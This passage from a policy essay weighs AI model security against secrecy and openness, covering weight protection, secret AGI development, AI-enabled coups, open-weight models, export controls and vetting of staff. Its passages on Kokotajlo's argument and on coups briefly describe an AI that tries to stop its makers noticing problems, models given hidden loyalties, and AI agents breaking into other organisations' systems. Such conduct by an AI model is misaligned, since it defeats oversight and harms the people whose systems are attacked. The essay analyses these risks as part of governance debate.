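China's response makes a global agreement look distant. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei also wants stricter limits on chip sales to China, so China has some reason to see his plan that way. American companies may still be able to slow down without China if their lead is large enough, but a lead of six to nine months leaves less room than the year or two that Amodei would like.

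METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which is awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. However, METR's figures mostly cover the months before he published his call on 12 September, so they do not show that he was insincere. The next set of figures will be a better test of whether he meant it.

### What to do under any forecast

Some measures deal with dangers that already exist, so their value doesn't depend much on forecasts of AI progress. Criminals and resentful employees can steal model weights today, and within about a year a company can reduce the number of copies it keeps and the number of people with access. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, so companies need to search their records and tell the victims. Hospitals and power companies should repair their software and replace old encryption even if AI stops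 improving.

Government expertise is almost as safe an investment. IFP's fully equipped testing centre would cost $84 million a year, which is small next to the damage that even one serious mistake about a frontier model could do. The centre's staff can test normal products if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If AI improves as fast as Mowshowitz fears, the government will need them very soon, and it can't hire and train 185 people in a month.

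Whether a company should spend tens of billions of dollars on a full set of secure sites depends on when it will need them. The sites are a good investment if the need comes around 2030, but they would probably be too late for 2027. If the need came only in 2040, they would be a waste, because the chips inside would be long out of date. The case for a broad slowdown depends even more on an early date. People who disagree about the forecasts will reasonably disagree about both measures.

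People who disagree about how urgent the investment is should find it easier to agree on shortening the time it takes to build protection. In the invented timetable, a company that starts now and can build in one year instead of three cuts its expected time without protection from 0.6 years to zero. Someone who rules out 2027 also benefits, because a one-year building time lets them wait until the end of 2028 without adding risk. Tested designs, shielded walls in data centres that are being built anyway and a working vetting system would all shorten the building time, and they cost far less than the finished sites.

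## Secrecy, openness and concentrated power

Some people who are as worried about AI as Aschenbrenner think better protection could also do harm, because a company or government that locks a model away may also hide it. Whether protecting a model requires hiding it depends on the difference between security, which controls who can take or alter a system, and secrecy, which controls who may know of it.

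A project can be kept secret from the public or lawmakers without being secure against theft, and the reverse is also possible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked hard to stay hidden from Congress but failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. The US Treasury publishes how much gold it keeps at Fort Knox without making the gold easier to steal.

How far an AI company can follow the Treasury's example depends on the kind of information.

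| Information | How much publication helps a thief or rival | Who outside the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Completely | Hardly anyone, unless the developer means to share the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Almost as much | Examiners, now and then |
| Details of the defences | A good deal | Examiners; the public needs to know which attackers they stop |
| What the model can do | A little, since it shows which model is worth stealing | Everyone who has to prepare for it |
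| The safety case (the developer's argument that the model is safe) | Hardly at all | Researchers who might find a mistake in it |
| Who may use the model, and for what | Hardly at all | Voters, legislators and courts |

A company can therefore guard its weights closely and still tell the public most of what it needs to know. Protecting insights is harder to reconcile with openness, because they are protected only while few people know them. In practice, companies tend to introduce both kinds of protection together. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems to Prevent*, describes OpenAI's "information tenting" of 2025. For security, the company blocked its computers from connecting to the internet without approval. It also kept new algorithms and products secret from some of its own employees, which leaves fewer colleagues who might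 notice a danger.

### Who would find out?

Suppose a company keeps its best model at an isolated site, and the model can break into banks' computer systems. If the company sold the model online, customers and hobbyists would probably discover this within days. At the isolated site, only the staff and any evaluators the company lets in can discover it. CAISSI would learn of it if the company chose to share the model.

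Another route is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A state official might read about the bank-robbing model up to three months later, if the company had assessed the risk. The state can keep the summaries confidential, so the banks might still not be told.

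In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced new capabilities three to nine months after they first appeared internally. He expected the gap to grow. Even if it doesn't, it will cover more progress if development speeds up. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

### Fewer people to notice a mistake

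Kokotajlo gave that guess in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which makes the best-known case against secret development. His argument has four steps:

1. A company could build AGI and keep it secret for months.
2. Its leaders would want to, since they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown.
3. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which worries to take seriously.
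4. So small a group would probably miss something, and a single failure could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its makers and tries to stop them noticing.

He expects the company to tell the president about its secret project, partly to protect itself against its own staff. If an employee raises the alarm, a president who knew nothing about the project may shut it down, while one who has already agreed to help keep it from China may see the employee as a traitor.

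Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does.

The first step is open to doubt. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects steady acceleration and a lot of competition instead of a sudden jump by one isolated company. If several companies reach the same capability within months of each other, one of them will probably announce it. The second step has held up only partly. Anthropic was more open than Kokotajlo predicted, because it let METR examine results from unreleased models and publish its conclusions, though with heavy redactions.

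The fourth step is the hardest to test. The attack on Hugging Face gives it some support, because the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage hadn't heard about the agents' message board. Nobody had to hide it from them, and stricter compartments would make such gaps more common.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which terrorists can't get the weights but the public knows what the best models can do. Once a model passes a certain test score, the company would publish its best internal results. It would also publish its safety case and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. And it would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally.

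Publishing scores and a safety case weakens security only a little, but giving 10,000 researchers access to the model would weaken it more. A link of one megabit a second out of an SL5 enclave carries about 31,000 tokens a second, so if all the researchers worked at once, each would get about three tokens a second. If only 500 worked at any moment, each would get a comfortable 62 or so, but the company's own agents would have no capacity left. Researchers working from home would also need a copy of the model outside the isolated network, and a few of the account holders might want to distil it.

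A less demanding version would let researchers send in tests for the company's staff to run, since a page of scores uses almost none of the link's capacity. The researchers would learn less, because they couldn't follow up on a strange answer immediately, and they would have to trust the staff to run the tests properly. Kokotajlo acknowledges that his proposals have drawbacks and is less sure of them than of the problem.

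### Power in a few hands

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the country running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

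They see three main dangers. A leader could openly build AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody could secretly give a model a loyalty that outsiders can't detect. Or a small group could be the only people with access to abilities that help in a coup, such as hacking and military planning. Tight security makes the third danger worse if it means fewer people can use the best model.

The objection applies even if good people are in charge. Kokotajlo once thought that good people should get AGI first to stop bad people from seizing power with it. He now thinks the good people would be tempted too. For example, they might fear a trial over their earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it.

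Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about how earlier coups worked and what future models will be able to do. That reasoning seems sound within its limits. But weak security would not help prevent a coup, because an ambitious general or a foreign spy could exploit it too, and anyone who can tamper with a model's training could plant a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues themselves want strong information security.

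Concerns about concentrated power centre on the people who control the model. The RAND experts who wanted access cut to the low tens of people meant access to the weights, which a company can limit to 30 people while thousands use the model. An insider plotting to seize power would need to use the model unmonitored or change what it is loyal to, and a rule against copying the weights does little to stop either.

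### Models that anyone can download

Supporters of open weights object that governments will use security rules to restrict freely available models, which defenders and smaller countries depend on, and that the rules won't stop dangerous AI from spreading.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 support the second point. They covered every foreign person, and because the company couldn't tell its users' nationalities, it cut off everybody. A hospital in Brazil that had built its defences on Fable 5 would have lost them that day because of a decision in Washington. If it had run a downloaded model on its own computers instead, it would have kept its defences, and it would not have had to send patients' records to an American company.

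Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, though they think the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* warns that Washington may ban Chinese models because of unproven allegations of improper distillation. It argues that using national security law to protect a company's intellectual property is an abuse of that law, and that a company with such a complaint can go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. For capable models, the article recommends safety testing instead of a ban. The American agencies' advisory on distillation has since made the allegations more credible, but it is not a court finding, and the article's point that these complaints belong before the trade commission still stands.

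The objection is weak against protecting weights that companies keep private. RAND's levels, California's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act don't restrict published weights, so companies can still publish their models. The 2025 AI Action Plan even encouraged open models. The objection is stronger against rules that require approval before release, because a developer can correct a model it runs itself but can't recall one that people have downloaded. A cautious regulator may therefore refuse open models much more often than closed ones.

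Advocates of openness also face a problem. If a model is so dangerous that its developer should spend billions keeping it from China, it makes no sense to let another company give away an equally capable one. Open models are only some months behind, so this conflict could arise soon after any company reaches SL5. Supporters of open models could answer that defenders will have used those months to prepare, but that answer is good only if defenders have actually done so.

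### Decisions behind a security label

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

Suppose government testers find that a face-matching model used by police is wrong far more often about one ethnic group. Defendants can raise the finding in court if it is published, but if it is in a classified report with the results of hacking tests, their lawyers may never learn of it.

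The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a civil rights question can become a security question. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, hearing the case on appeal, said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part.

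The case also partly answers the concern, because the dispute was heard in open court despite the security label. But Anthropic had a contract to lose and could afford to sue. People whose messages a model has searched may not know it happened. Anthropic also says it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings.

Defenders of the security framing can fairly say that some intelligence about attackers and some test questions have to stay secret, as with the classified benchmark. That justifies hiding those particular facts, but not who made a decision, under which rule, or how to appeal it. Nor is it a reason to have the same officials decide about privacy. Toh mainly objects to placing the government's expertise with security officials, and a government could build that expertise just as well at NIST or a consumer protection agency.

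### The dispute over foreign-born staff

These issues also affect individual employees, because governments and companies have to decide whom they can trust. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The June controls therefore cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry protested.

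In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Department to impose such a ban at its laboratories, excluding all Chinese citizens. The laboratories had cleared about 3,200 of them in the 2024 fiscal year. According to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs over AI*, the senators argued that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the department can't properly vet so many people. The point about intimidation is a good one, because a background check can't detect threats that haven't been made yet.

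NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told a podcast he was "90% sure" China had spies inside both companies. The article gives no evidence for the figure. Coxon wants compulsory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry.

Although a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept out Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, Google could have caught him by looking at what he did. According to the indictment described in ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese*, he took part in investor meetings in China while employed at Google. The company discovered his other jobs only after he had resigned, when it learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

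The same ban would have missed Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. A ban on foreign persons, as export law defines them, would probably have missed him too, because Mint notes that he was a lawful permanent resident and export law treats such residents like citizens. The evidence against him concerns his conduct. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors say he had no permission to enter it.

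Any ban by nationality leaves a gap because it doesn't cover citizens. An American with debts can sell secrets, and an American with parents in Shanghai is as easy to threaten as a Chinese colleague with parents there.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are foreign nationals. Four employees are spies, and three of those are foreign. A ban on foreigners would remove three spies and 397 honest people. If screening everyone's contacts and conduct would catch two spies and wrongly exclude 20 people, then the ban would leave one spy where screening would leave two, but it would also exclude 377 more honest employees.

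American AI companies could hardly do without foreign researchers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2023 that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many of them will be citizens by now. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. China actively recruits such researchers. Employees dismissed because of their nationality would take what they know with them, so a ban meant to protect algorithmic insights could send some of those insights to a competitor in Beijing.

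This unfairness has a precedent. Under the "China Initiative" of Trump's first term, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026).

A better approach is to match the screening to the harm an employee could do. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes simple checks for most staff and a closer look at the foreign contacts of those who query unreleased models or run tests for biological and cyber weapons. The few who can move weights or switch off safeguards would face something like a government clearance. If 30 of the 1,000 employees can reach the weights, only those 30 would go through the strictest checks, and most spies would start in jobs with little access to anything worth stealing. The proposal is based on an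 existing rule for military technology, under which screening covers regular travel, continuing contacts and business ties rather than nationality alone.

This is fairer than a ban, but the closer checks will still fall mostly on researchers who grew up in China, because they are much more likely to have family there. A company may also be legally required to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons tests, because American policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data.

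The vetting can also become secret. California entitles job applicants to a copy of certain background reports, but Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. One solution is for the government to keep the file and give the company only a recommendation. A researcher could then lose her access without finding out why or having a chance to point out that she had been confused with someone else. Letting her appeal to an official who has read the file but played no part in the recommendation would remove some of the unfairness.

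### Designs that keep security without secrecy

A company could publish what its best internal model can do without releasing the model. This would mostly answer Kokotajlo's complaint that outsiders don't know what exists, and it would answer part of Toh's if the results covered privacy and discrimination as well as weapons. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is the situation Kokotajlo most fears. Without audits, a company could leave its best model out of the published results. Publication would also do little about concentrated power, since people could know what a model can do and still have no say in how its owners use it.

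Whistleblowers can report what the official results omit. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires them to set up an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may not be covered, and it doesn't extend to telling a newspaper. In 2024 OpenAI stopped asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, after the practice became public. Strictly compartmentalising a project weakens these channels, because someone who sees only a small part of it may not recognise a danger. If the White House is helping to keep the project secret, a federal official may be the wrong person to tell, and a channel to members of Congress from both parties would be safer.

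Outsiders with security clearances could inspect what can't be published, such as defences and training methods. They would answer the objection about scrutiny better than published scores do, although a dozen examiners can't replace thousands of researchers. Whether they also address Toh and Davidson's concern depends on whom they report to. The executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them, so a president who dislikes an examiner's findings could easily remove the examiner. Examiners who report to Congress and can publish an unclassified summary would be harder to silence.

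Requiring several people's consent is the most direct protection against a coup, provided the rule covers changes to a model's aims and safeguards as well as copying. Suppose three people must approve every such change, and each would go along with an improper order one time in five. If they decide independently, all three will agree in 0.8 per cent of cases. But if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who refuses, he can keep replacing people until all three comply, which would take 15 candidates on average. At least one of the three should therefore owe the job to somebody else, such as a court or a legislature. That person also needs enough technical help to understand the changes.

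None of these designs helps the hospital that depends on an open model. The hospital needs a rule that restricts models based on their test results, regardless of who made them, with a threshold published before developers start training. Even then, a useful open model may cross the threshold, and the regulator will have to weigh the model's value to the hospital's defences against its value to attackers, who would download it too.
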